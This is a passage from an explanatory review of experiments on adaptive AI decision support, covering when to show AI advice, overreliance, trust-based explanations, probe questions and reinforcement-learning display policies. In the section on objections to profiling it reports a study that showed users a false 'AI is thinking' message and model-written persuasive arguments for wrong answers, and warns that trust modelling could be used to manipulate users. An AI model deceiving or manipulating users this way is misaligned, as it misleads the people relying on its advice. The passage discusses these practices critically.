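Swaroop and colleagues compared puzzles on which the timing was random and inferred that choosing the timing by difficulty would help. They didn't test a policy that does this in either experiment. Such a policy would have to switch between formats, and switching could itself be harmful. In the first experiment, people who got a random mix of formats were less accurate under time pressure than people who always got the same format (0.65, compared with 0.72 and 0.75). There was no significant difference in the second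 experiment.

How timing should change as people tire is even less clear. In the pilot paper, Swaroop and colleagues suggested slowing people down to make them more accurate, and speculated that people with a high need for cognition might make fewer mistakes late in a session. Their samples were too small to tell. In the 2024 study, people who overrelied more in the first ten minutes also tended to do so in the second ten. Their ranking stayed roughly the same, but everyone could still have become more careless.

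### Time pressure favours whatever came first

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out that in two earlier studies, people with less time tended to stay with the first answer they had. When Rastogi and colleagues showed people the AI's answer first, those with less time were less likely to move away from it when it was wrong. When Cao and colleagues asked for people's own answers first, those with less time were less likely to switch to the AI's. Time pressure may therefore increase overreliance when the AI's advice comes first and underreliance when people answer first.

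Mastrianni and colleagues' own experiment illustrates the second problem. They asked 35 clinicians to judge whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians listened to a report of about 90 seconds while the patient's details appeared on a display. In some cases, the AI's recommendations appeared at the end of the report, when the clinicians had 30 seconds left to answer.

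In 103 of the 306 decisions where the AI's recommendation was correct, the clinician answered and moved on before it appeared. In another 66, the clinician had already chosen the wrong answer when the recommendation appeared, and switched in only 15.

Clinicians were still more accurate with the display and recommendations than with no AI support (the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high), while the display alone made no significant difference. But the recommendations may have contributed little to this improvement. Clinicians' accuracy did not differ significantly between cases with correct and incorrect recommendations. Even the answers they settled on before the recommendations appeared were right more often in these cases (64%) than in cases without AI support (56%).

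A recommendation at the start of the report could have reached everyone, but it would have been based on incomplete information. In an emergency, evidence keeps arriving, so advice shown early can be less accurate. The alien puzzles don't have this problem, because all the information is on the screen from the beginning.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, found that giving people more time can reverse whether early or late help works better. Their 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated. They had seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay defending their decision. Some could use a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for the first third of the session, the last third or all of it. Essays gained points for valid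 arguments, references to the documents and judgments of the documents' trustworthiness, and lost points for errors and repetition.

| Access to the chatbot | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, both groups that had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than the group that got it late. With 30 minutes, the order reversed, though no two groups differed significantly. The change between the two time limits was itself significant (p < .001), so the evidence that the effect of timing depends on how much time people have is stronger than the evidence that early help does harm when they have plenty of time.

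The order seems to matter as well as the time people spend thinking alone. In the 30-minute sessions, the early and late groups each had 20 minutes without the chatbot. Compared with the 10-minute sessions, the late group produced 1.8 more arguments that the chatbot hadn't given them, but the early group produced only 0.3 more. Late access did not raise essay scores above those of people without a chatbot, but it made the arguments less one-sided.

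The study used one long writing task with a chatbot, so the result may not carry over to a series of short questions with one recommendation each. It varied the time available but not the difficulty of the task.

People don't always prefer the order that works better. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied people who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. On measures based on the number of awakenings, they improved about four times as much when they scored a recording first and then checked it with the AI as when they had the AI from the start. Many still preferred having it from the start because it made them feel faster and more confident.

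Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice doesn't always work either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence in psychiatric patients, in which three cognitive forcing designs did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

### Giving people more time when the AI is unsure

Rastogi and colleagues came closer to testing an adaptive policy. They always showed the AI's answer first but varied how long people had to decide: 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. They reasoned that anchoring does little harm when the AI is probably right, so if total time is limited, people should get more of it on questions where the AI may be wrong.

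Overall performance was roughly the same as under the other policies tested, but people were better at rejecting the AI's answer when the AI was unsure and wrong. This benefit appeared when the system also told people how confident the AI was, so the extra time alone may not have been enough.

None of these experiments used each question's difficulty to choose between advice-first and answer-first, so none directly tested the policy that the alien pilots suggested in 2023. The experiments from 2025 and 2026 varied the timing, the time available or the type of support.

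### How can a system tell which questions are hard?

The most direct measure of difficulty is how often people have got a question wrong without help. Test designers often use the Rasch model, which puts people's ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance rises to 73% if their ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. A system could use these probabilities to show one person the advice before they try a question and show another person the advice after they try the same question.

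These estimates need a lot of data. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used questions from the US medical licensing exam, each answered by more than 300 medical students. A new question, patient or loan application has no such record, so a system would have to estimate its difficulty from similar cases.

Li and colleagues tested whether language models could estimate difficulty directly. They gave over 20 models exam questions with the correct answers and compared the models' difficulty ratings with students' results. The models averaged 0.28 on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. The average on the medical questions was 0.13. Models released since the study may do better, but the more capable models in the study did not reliably estimate difficulty more accurately.

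An easier option is to treat the AI's own uncertainty as a sign of difficulty, as Swaroop and colleagues suggest. This can work well where the same things make a question hard for both people and the AI. Mastrianni and colleagues used a statistical model to identify "borderline" decisions, where a patient's risk was neither clearly high nor clearly low. Clinicians' odds of being right were almost six times as high on the other decisions.

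This method would have failed in the alien task, though, because the AI was equally likely to recommend the best medicine on every puzzle, so its reliability couldn't show which puzzles people found hard. With real questions, Li and colleagues similarly found that the models' errors were an even worse guide to which questions students found hard than the models' difficulty ratings were. Many questions that were hard for students were trivial for the models. The models' ratings were also barely better than chance at predicting the models' own mistakes.

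Response time is easy to record but has several causes, so a long pause can mean that someone is stuck or that they are being careful. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people took 14 seconds on average to decide whether to revise an answer, and slower decisions were slightly less accurate, which is consistent with their being harder. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people making diagnoses with AI support took longer when the stakes were higher, and everyone was faster with the AI than without it.

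Time spent after the advice appears is harder still to interpret. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people who took longer at this point changed their answers more, but notes that the extra time partly reflects the decision to move the slider. Response time is also known too late to decide whether advice should appear with the question. It is better suited to a system that waits and offers help only when someone is taking unusually long.

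The best timing depends on how accurate the AI is, as well as on how hard the question is for people. Suppose there are two kinds of hard question, and a person working alone gets half of each kind right. The AI gets 95% of the first kind right and 50% of the second. On the first kind, someone who copied every answer would score 95% and save time, so it is better to show the advice first even though the questions are hard. Asking the person to answer first could even lower the score because, as Mastrianni and colleagues note, delaying advice can make people less willing to accept it, whether or not it is right. On the second kind, copying gains nothing on average, and answering first gives the person a better chance of catching the AI's mistakes.

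## Which traits of the user are worth adapting to?

A system could adapt its advice to a user's stable traits, such as personality and expertise, to states that change during use, such as trust and fatigue, or to observed behaviour, such as how often the user has copied wrong advice. The information it uses has to be available early enough to act on and has to predict which form of support will work best for that user.

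Many studies show only that some people do better than others. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* pools studies of doctors who read scans with AI. Once the analysis accounted for the type of scan, junior doctors did worse than senior ones. But the gap may have been even larger without AI, so this result doesn't show which group the AI helped more.

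A trait should change the display policy only if the best form of support differs between people. A difference in how much people gain from advice may not be enough. If advice raises one person's accuracy by 10 points and another's by 3, both should see it unless its drawbacks outweigh the smaller gain.

### Need for cognition

Need for cognition is a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. Short versions have four or six questions, so a system could easily ask them before the user's first decision. The hope is that people who enjoy thinking will benefit from designs that make them think, while others need something simpler.

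*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reviews earlier experiments on need for cognition, which had mixed results. In a meal-planning experiment with cognitive forcing designs, people with a high need for cognition generally did better. In a maze-solving experiment, the trait had no detectable effect on overreliance. In one study of music recommendations, explanations raised the confidence of people with a low need for cognition and lowered it for those with a high need, but a follow-up by the same group found no such effect.

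Cau and Spano then asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications, with no AI, with an AI's prediction alone, or with one of four kinds of explanation added. Need for cognition predicted neither accuracy (p = .78) nor mental effort (p = .47). But participants saw all the information at once, and Cau and Spano suspect the trait matters mainly when people have to request an explanation or give their own answer before seeing the AI's advice.

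Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, gave people personality questionnaires before the alien medicine puzzles described in the previous section. In the first experiment, with 147 people, those who overrelied more had a significantly lower need for cognition and were less open to experience. In the second, with 526 people, neither difference was significant, but overreliers were more agreeable and less neurotic. They also scored lower on actively open-minded thinking (willingness to consider different opinions), which the first experiment hadn't measured. Swaroop and colleagues' 2024 study had found only marginal correlations between overreliance and personality.

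When the traits that appear to matter change from one experiment to the next, that suggests the relationships are weak or due to chance. If a researcher tests six unrelated traits and none has a real effect, there is a 26% chance that at least one will look significant. The result for open-minded thinking was strong (p < .001) and deserves another test, but so far no personality questionnaire looks reliable enough to decide who sees advice. Some researchers, including Buçinca and colleagues, have nevertheless trained policies that use need for cognition as an input.

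### Expertise and self-knowledge

Expertise seems a more promising basis for adaptation, because a novice has more to gain from good advice, but it is unclear how to measure expertise. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools, which a hospital would already have on file, did not reliably predict how much AI assistance affected a radiologist's performance.

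*The virtual reference radiologist* suggests the opposite, since less experienced radiologists reading CT and MRI scans improved the most. But AI assistance raised the number of cases with the correct diagnosis among the radiologist's top three only from 181 to 188 out of 240, a difference that was not statistically significant. Splitting a gain of seven cases by experience and type of scan leaves very few in each group.

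A direct test of ability may work better than a job history. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. Two thirds of the participants saw an AI's estimate on half the faces. The other faces, which everyone judged alone, provided two measures for each participant:

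- Ability is the share of faces the participant put on the correct side of 21.
- Calibration is how closely their average confidence matched that share. Someone who is 75% confident on average and right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated.

The AI's estimates raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. People with low ability gained more, and at any given level of ability, people with better calibration gained more. Caplin and colleagues' statistical model implies roughly these gains for people one standard deviation above or below average on each measure:

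| | Well calibrated | Poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 9.7 points | 7.0 points |
| High ability | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |

Self-knowledge matters because people have to judge when the AI is more likely to be right than they are. Overconfident participants lost more on faces where the AI was right, and underconfident ones lost more where it was wrong. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a similar earlier finding that people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI.

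However, all four gains in the table are positive, so these measures give no reason to hide the AI's estimate from any of the four groups. The AI outperformed about 94% of the people working alone, so its advice is unlikely to do harm on average. Caplin and colleagues suggest training people to judge their own accuracy, and cite evidence that even sessions of under an hour can help. They didn't test such training or any form of adaptive advice in their experiment.

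Ability may matter more for the kind of help people get. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), people could request hints while solving logic puzzles. When the hints revealed half the answer, people who had scored low on an unaided test asked for them earlier and more often than high scorers did. After the hints stopped, the gap between low and high scorers was wider than among people who never had hints. A designer might therefore give weaker solvers a different kind of hint, though Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

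People's beliefs about their ability can also matter independently of the ability itself, as they did for the self-rated experts in Wolczynski and colleagues' finance experiment.

### Trust that changes during use

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) measured trust by asking participants after each question, once they had learned the correct answer, to rate from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them. Each participant answered 30 questions in an answer-first design that also showed the AI's confidence. Some participants were doctors choosing among four possible diagnoses, and others were laypeople with degrees choosing between two answers to school science questions. Each condition had 20 doctors or 30 laypeople.

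Trust predicted what people did on the next question. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong and differed from their own, doctors switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the AI's diagnosis was right and differed from theirs, they rejected it 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

These percentages pool answers from many people, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from changes in a person's trust. A doctor who distrusts AI throughout will contribute many low-trust answers, so part of the pattern may reflect stable differences between doctors.

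Srinivasan and Thomason then changed the assistant's behaviour whenever trust was very low or very high:

| Trust rating | What changed | Effect at those ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | The AI's answer came with an argument for it | Underreliance fell by 13–31% and accuracy rose by 10–19% |
| Above 8 | The AI's answer came with reasons it might be wrong | Overreliance fell by 10–23% and accuracy rose by 8–20% |
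| Below 5 | People saw an "AI is thinking" message for 10 seconds | No clear improvement |
| Above 8 | People had to wait 10 seconds before giving a final answer | Overreliance fell and accuracy rose |

The ranges cover the doctors and two groups of laypeople, one of which worked with an overconfident AI. Only laypeople took part in the tests of the message and the pause. Using both kinds of explanation in one session, each at its own trust level, worked better than using either alone.

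Most of these tests used a simulated AI, but a smaller test with 60 laypeople used a real language model, Llama 3.1. When trust was below 5 or above 8, adapting the explanations raised accuracy from 58.4% to 67.8%. Underreliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and overreliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%.

These accuracy figures cover only questions where the person's first answer differed from the AI's and their trust was at one of the extremes, so the effect on a whole session is smaller. The explanations may also have changed who reported low trust. If they raised trust among the people who were easiest to persuade, those who still reported low trust would be a different mix of people from those who did so without explanations.

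Still, there is some evidence that using explanations selectively helps. Doctors who got a supporting argument on every question were less accurate than doctors who got none, but showing arguments only when trust was low improved accuracy.

This method requires a measure of how much the person trusts the system. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the AI's recent accuracy, its confidence and the person's own results. Their estimates correlated with people's trust ratings at only 0.25 to 0.51. The estimates were also poor at detecting very high or very low trust, scoring at most 0.5 on a measure where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. For now, people would have to keep rating their trust themselves. In a separate check, giving these ratings didn't noticeably change how much people relied on the AI, but a rating after every decision would be a burden in a busy clinic.

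Opinions of AI can also change without affecting decisions. *Annie, Are You Okay?* describes an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label didn't change their accuracy or how much they relied on the advice. Srinivasan and Thomason note that high trust may be appropriate when the AI is much more accurate than the person, so a better rule might compare trust with the AI's actual reliability instead of using fixed thresholds.

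Fatigue also changes during use, but none of these experiments adapted to it. Caplin and colleagues spread the faces with AI help across the session so that tiredness would affect faces with and without help about equally. In their pilots, performance didn't decline over 100 faces, but those sessions lasted about 15 minutes, much less than a hospital shift.

### How often a person copies wrong advice

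The 2025 study by Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance directly, again with 20 minutes of alien puzzles under time pressure. It classed the half of participants with higher overreliance rates as "overreliers" and the rest as "not-overreliers".

Outside an experiment, a system usually can't calculate this rate because it has no correct answers to check the AI's advice against. Swaroop and colleagues therefore added probe questions, for which they knew the answers and deliberately showed wrong advice. Easy probes distinguished the groups better than hard ones, presumably because almost anyone may follow the AI on a hard puzzle. Two probes, which people reached after about six minutes on average, identified a person's group with 92% accuracy. Adding response times, general agreement with the AI or personality scores didn't improve the accuracy.

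The 92% may be too high. Swaroop and colleagues say in one place that it is for predicting behaviour on later puzzles, and in another that it is for predicting the overreliance rate over the first ten minutes, which include the probes. At the pace people worked, probes probably made up about half of the imperfect advice they saw in that time. If the second description is right, the prediction was partly tested on the same probe responses it was based on.

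In the second experiment, everyone got a random mix of support until they had answered two probes. They were then randomly assigned a policy for the rest of the session. The policy for overreliers showed advice before they answered when the AI was certain, and none when it was uncertain. The policy for not-overreliers always showed advice, usually before they answered. A "swapped" condition gave each group the other group's policy. The table shows each group's average score minus the AI's, with seconds per puzzle in brackets.

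| | Overreliers | Not-overreliers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 0.03 (33) | 0.05 (51) | 0.04 (42) |
| Swapped | −0.03 (38) | 0.08 (40) | 0.03 (39) |
| Always advice-first | −0.03 (31) | 0.09 (44) | 0.04 (38) |
| Random mix | −0.10 (39) | 0.09 (49) | 0.00 (44) |

Overreliers scored significantly higher with the personalised policy than with any other. Participants who did not overrely were about equally accurate with every policy, but the personalised one made them slower than the swapped policy or always showing the advice first. Across all participants, accuracy did not differ significantly between policies (p = .11), and people scored the same with the personalised policy as when the advice always came first.

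The swapped condition raises doubts about whether the grouping was needed. It gave not-overreliers the policy designed for overreliers, and they scored 0.08, were faster than with any other policy and rated the AI as most helpful. So a single policy that hides advice from everyone when the AI is uncertain might have done at least as well as two personalised ones. The first experiment doesn't settle this, because not-overreliers scored 0.00 with the swapped policy and 0.03 with their own, a difference that was not statistically significant.

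Hiding uncertain advice was also unusually effective in this task because the AI was "uncertain" exactly when its recommendation was wrong. The overreliers' policy therefore hid every wrong recommendation and no correct or second-best ones. A real AI's uncertainty is a much less reliable sign of error, so hiding its uncertain advice would also remove some correct answers.

People's behaviour also changed with the policy. Not-overreliers followed wrong advice 18% of the time under the random mix and 41% of the time under the policy designed for them. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that a long stretch of mixed support teaches people to check the AI's answers, and that early personalisation interrupts this learning. If so, overreliance depends partly on what the person has seen so far, and a label assigned after six minutes could soon be out of date.

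A high overreliance rate also doesn't show that someone should get less advice. Raees and Papangelis define appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. A person who copies everything doesn't meet that definition, but may still do far better than they would alone if the AI is accurate enough.

### Overreliant, or just unlucky?

Suppose 80% of users copy wrong advice 30% of the time and the other 20% copy it 70% of the time. A system labels people as overreliers if they copy at least three of the first five wrong recommendations they see. A user from the first group has a 16% chance of being labeled an overrelier. Out of 100 users, the system will label about 30 as overreliers, and about 13 of them will be from the first group.

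Collecting even that much evidence takes time. If the AI is right on 80% of questions, a user will need 25 questions on average to see five wrong recommendations. After only five questions, a third of users won't have seen any.

Chance can also make a useless policy look effective. In this example, the 30 labelled users copied about 71% of the first five wrong recommendations. They will copy only about 53% of later wrong recommendations even if the system changes nothing, because those who happened to copy more than usual will return to their usual rate. To find out whether adaptation works, a designer has to compare labelled users who get the new policy with labelled users who don't.

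A more cautious system would start from the average for all users, 38% here, and adjust it slowly for each user. If it gives that average the weight of ten earlier observations, its estimate for someone who copied three of five wrong recommendations is 45% instead of 60%. Probe questions also help by supplying wrong advice early and on easy questions, where the two groups should differ most.

Measures of ability have the same problem. Caplin and colleagues estimated each person's accuracy from 80 unaided answers. At 65% accuracy, chance alone gives that estimate a standard error of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap of about 6 points that their model found between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles. They checked that this noise didn't explain their calibration result, but a display policy needs accurate estimates for each person, which are harder to get than a pattern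 across 732 people.

### Objections to profiling users

Srinivasan and Thomason warn that a system could use its model of a person's trust to mislead or manipulate them. They recommend telling users that the assistant models their trust. They say their own interventions are meant to help people notice when trust is interfering with their reasoning.

Some of their materials would still be hard to defend outside an experiment. For most of the tests, they had a language model write a convincing argument for every possible answer, so people with low trust sometimes saw a persuasive argument for a wrong one. The "AI is thinking" message was untrue, because the AI did no extra reasoning. Giving people time to reconsider, or honest reasons for doubt, is easier to justify.

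People may also object that everyone should get the same information. Srinivasan and Thomason reply that explanations can increase overreliance and that showing them selectively can improve decisions, but they accept that this won't suit every setting. One compromise is to let people open hidden advice on request, so that the policy only decides what is shown by default. But people who overrely on advice might open it every time, which would leave the policy with little effect.

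Hiding advice from everyone who relies on it heavily could hurt the people who need it most. In Caplin and colleagues' experiment, people with low ability gained the most from AI, and in Wu and colleagues' study, they relied on it more. The risk is smaller if the system hides only advice that is likely to be wrong, as the policy for overreliers did.

Giving everyone the same assistance can also produce unequal results. When everyone in Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment saw the advice first, overreliers' scores relative to the AI were 0.12 lower than other participants' scores. With the personalised policies, the gap was 0.02. The gap narrowed partly because the other participants scored lower, although their drop was not statistically significant.

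The system's owner may also have different priorities from its users. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that a company selling an assistant to clinicians may worry more about overreliance, for which it could be liable, than about underreliance. Such a company could too readily label doctors as overreliant and hide advice that would have helped their patients. A hospital could guard against this by insisting on setting the relative weight of the two errors itself.

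Another problem with probe questions is that they deliberately give people wrong advice. Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that in a clinic this would either put a real patient at risk or require a fake one, whom doctors would recognise. A hospital could instead run probes in training sessions on old cases, but doctors may be more careful in training than at the end of a long shift.

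## Can adaptive help improve decisions now and skill later?

The help that most improves a person's current answer may teach them the least. Someone who copies a correct AI recommendation gets the question right but may learn nothing that would help them answer a similar question without the AI.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) describes randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI help, but did significantly worse and were more likely to give up without it. Liu suggests the AI had led them to expect immediate answers.

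*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern for logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when asking cost less, and those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. This evidence is weaker than Liu's because people chose whether to ask, and less skilled solvers may ask more often, as they did in Wu and colleagues' puzzle study.

How much the later loss matters depends on how often the person will work alone. Suppose someone answers 20 questions with help, getting 90% right with recommendations or 75% with only explanations. Working alone afterwards, they get 60% right if they had recommendations and 70% if they had explanations. With recommendations, they get three more answers right during the first 20 questions, but one fewer for every ten they later answer alone. Explanations therefore lead to more correct answers overall if the person will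 answer more than 30 questions alone.

### Planning over a sequence of questions

In this example, a contextual bandit such as Modiste would choose recommendations every time, because the benefit of explanations appears only later. Reinforcement learning can take later results into account. It has four basic parts:

- The state is what the system knows when it makes a choice.
- The action is the choice, which here means a form of support.
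- The reward is a number that measures how well things went.
- The policy is the rule that assigns an action to each state, so here it is a display policy.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained some policies to improve people's current answers and others to improve the answers they later give without help. "Offline" means the system learns from stored data and its policy stays fixed during use, so designers can inspect the policy before anyone relies on it.

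### Choosing exercises for fictional people

Participants read a short description of a fictional person and chose the better of two sets of exercises. One description featured Daniel, a 31-year-old cook who is obese, gets little exercise, and wants to become more flexible and lose weight. One set contained yoga, pilates and tai chi, and the other contained running, dancing and rope skipping.

An expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement, determined the right answers. In each question, one set was better because of one of four concepts: intensity, the person's goal, a medical condition or safety. For Daniel it was the goal, because yoga and pilates improve flexibility.

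The system could offer four forms of support:

- no help
- an explanation alone, such as "pilates supports flexibility goals"
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation on demand

Buçinca and colleagues simulated the AI and made it recommend the worse set on a fixed share of questions, chosen at random. On those questions, it gave a true but irrelevant explanation, for example that running would work the person as hard as they could manage.

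### What the system knew

The state combined five pieces of information:

- the person's need for cognition, high or low, from four questionnaire items
- the concept behind the current question
- whether the person had got at least about 60% of earlier questions on that concept right
- whether they had done well on three unaided questions at the start
- the AI's "uncertainty"

With four concepts and two values for everything else, there were 64 possible states.

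The last input recorded whether the AI's recommendation was right, which is much more information than its name suggests. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say it made the results easier to interpret. But each question had only two options, so the recommendation and this input together were enough to identify the correct answer. In principle, the system could have answered every question correctly by itself.

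The record of earlier answers has a different weakness, because it includes questions the person had help with. Someone who copied several correct recommendations would look knowledgeable.

### Learning what each form of support is worth

To train the policies, Buçinca and colleagues collected data from 142 people who each answered 33 questions. Nine of the questions were unaided tests. The other 24 came in two blocks of 12, and in each block the system randomly assigned one form of support to each concept. After each block, participants took an unaided test on every concept, so the researchers could link the help someone received on a concept, such as safety, to their next unaided answer about it.

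The reward for each question was

reward = (1 − λ) × (1 if the current answer is right, otherwise 0) + λ × (1 if the later test answer is right, otherwise 0)

λ has a different role here from the one in THREAD, where it weighed accuracy against cost. At λ = 0, only the current answer counts, and at λ = 1, only the later test counts. Buçinca and colleagues argue that the people who use such a system, and not their managers, should decide what it aims for.

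They then used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimated value for every combination of state and action. Each time a combination occurs in the data, the algorithm adjusts its value:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next state − old value)

α (alpha) is the learning rate, which sets how far one result moves the estimate. γ (gamma) is the discount factor, which sets how much the future counts. At γ = 0, the algorithm ignores everything after the current reward. At γ = 0.99, a reward 20 questions later still counts for about 82% of its full value.

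A hypothetical update shows how the two aims conflict. Suppose that in some state, showing only an explanation has a value of 0.60, α is 0.1, and the best value in the next state is 0.50. The person sees the explanation and gets the current question wrong, but later gets the test question right.

- The accuracy policy uses λ = 0 and γ = 0. The reward is 0, so the new value is 0.60 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.60) = 0.54.
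- The learning policy uses λ = 1 and γ = 0.99. The reward is 1, so the new value is 0.60 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 × 0.50 − 0.60) = 0.69.

The same two answers make explanations look worse for accuracy but better for learning. After 200 passes through the data, the policy for each state is the form of support with the highest value.

The accuracy policy has a γ of 0, so it doesn't plan ahead and works like a contextual bandit trained on stored data. The learning policy plans ahead, but help on one question can affect the next state only through the record of earlier answers, because the other inputs are either fixed for each person or random. Planning ahead therefore probably added little, and most of the information about learning came from linking each form of support directly to the later test.

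### What the policies chose for different people

Each level of need for cognition had 16 states in which the AI was right and 16 in which it was wrong. When the AI was right, the accuracy policies for the two groups were nearly the same. Both showed a recommendation with an explanation in 9 of the 16 states and an explanation alone in 5.

Where the AI was wrong, the policy for people with a high need for cognition gave no help in 13 states. The policy for people with a low need for cognition gave no help in 6 states and showed the on-demand button in another 6. The button was a safe choice for this group because they pressed it only 21% of the time in the training data, compared with 52% for people with a high need for cognition.

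The learning policies differed more. For people with a high need for cognition, the most common choice was a recommendation with an explanation (53% of states). For people with a low need, it was an explanation alone (50%), followed by the button (31%). Buçinca and colleagues interpret this to mean that people who don't naturally seek out effortful thinking need a design that prompts it.

To check whether need for cognition made a difference, the researchers shuffled the high and low labels among participants 1,000 times and retrained the policies each time. The real labels produced a bigger difference between the two learning policies than almost any shuffle did (p = .002). For the accuracy policies, the difference could be due to chance (p = .10).

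Buçinca and colleagues' result for learning shows that the two groups' data differed, but not that matching the policy to the group helps, because everyone with a trained policy got the one for their own group. Swaroop and colleagues tested whether matching affects overreliance by giving some people the other group's policy.

Some of the detail in the policies is probably noise. The 64 states and four forms of support make 256 combinations, and half of these occurred nine times or fewer in the training data. That may be why the accuracy policy for people with a high need for cognition showed them the recommendation in two of the states where it was wrong.

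### Accuracy improved in both experiments

The first experiment had 316 participants, who answered 21 questions with help and six test questions before and after. The AI was right on 71% of the 21 questions. Some participants got help from a policy trained for accuracy, some got help from one trained for learning, and the rest saw a recommendation with an explanation every time. In the table, "high" and "low" refer to need for cognition.

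| First experiment | With help, high | With help, low | Later test, high | Later test, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy policy | 75% | 70% | 61% | 56% |
| Learning policy | 66% | 68% | 61% | 66% |
| Constant recommendation | 67% | 65% | 63% | 64% |

The second experiment had 964 participants and compared more approaches. A combined policy gave equal weight to the current answer and the later test (λ = 0.5), a random policy chose among all forms of support at random, and another group always saw an explanation alone. Participants answered 15 questions with help, and nine test questions before and after. The AI was right on 73% of the questions answered with help.

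| Second experiment | With help, high | With help, low | Later test, high | Later test, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy policy | 75% | 77% | 63% | 62% |
| Combined policy | 72% | 73% | 64% | 62% |
| Learning policy | 67% | 68% | 60% | 62% |
| Random choice | 68% | 68% | 65% | 62% |
| Constant explanation alone | 69% | 70% | 62% | 66% |
| Constant recommendation | 69% | 67% | 63% | 58% |

In both experiments, people with the accuracy policy did significantly better than people who always saw a recommendation, whether their need for cognition was high or low. In the second, they also did significantly better than people with random support or constant explanations. The advantage over these three alternatives was 6 or 7 percentage points in accuracy for people with a high need for cognition and 7 to 10 points for people with a low need. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the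 combined policy and the accuracy policy.

This is a larger and more consistent gain than most display policies have achieved with real people. But the system had information about when the AI was wrong, and a rough calculation suggests that this could account for nearly all of the gain. In the first experiment, people who saw a wrong recommendation with its explanation chose the wrong set 63% of the time. Without help, people with a high need for cognition were wrong about 41% of the time. Hiding wrong recommendations would therefore prevent about 22 errors per 100 such questions. The AI was wrong on six of the 21 questions, so overall accuracy would rise by about 6 percentage points. The actual gains over constant recommendations were 8 and 5 points.

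The experiments didn't include a simple policy that shows everyone the recommendation when the AI is right and nothing when it is wrong. Without that comparison, they can't show whether need for cognition, skill or past answers added anything to accuracy. When Buçinca and colleagues removed the two measures of knowledge and retrained the policies, their choices moved towards this simple rule, but the retrained policies weren't tested on people.

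People assisted by the AI sometimes outperformed both people working alone and the AI alone. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition scored 59% alone and 75% with the accuracy policy, while the AI scored 71%. In the second, people with a low need for cognition scored 77% with the policy, while the AI scored 73%. Buçinca and colleagues report both advantages over the AI as significant (p = .006 and p = .01), though each was only about 4 points and the average assisted scores each had a standard error of 3 points.

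Harvard's engineering school wrote in a 2026 news item that the policies enabled complementarity "in many cases". The paper reports complementarity for one of the two groups in each experiment, a different group each time. It also compares the human-AI pair with the AI's recommendations, although the display system had information that could have produced a perfect score. These results are more limited than complementarity usually implies.

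People in the second experiment would have scored 89% if they had followed every correct recommendation and got 59% of the other questions right. They scored well below that because the policy didn't always show correct advice, and they rejected some of what it did show.

### Learning was much harder to improve

The first experiment contains the clearest sign of a conflict. Among people with a low need for cognition, those with the learning policy scored 66% on the later test, and those with the accuracy policy scored 56% (p = .02, after adjusting for scores before the help). On the questions with help, those with the accuracy policy had scored only 2 points higher, which wasn't significant.

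Taken at face value, these averages suggest the learning policy is better for almost anyone who will later work without AI advice. Over 21 questions, the accuracy policy produced about 0.4 more correct answers per person. The learning policy would make up that difference after about four unaided questions, if its advantage lasted.

The second experiment had the opposite result. The same kind of participant did 9 points better with help under the accuracy policy and scored the same on the later test under either policy, so there was no reason to choose the learning policy. The form of support made no significant overall difference to learning for either group.

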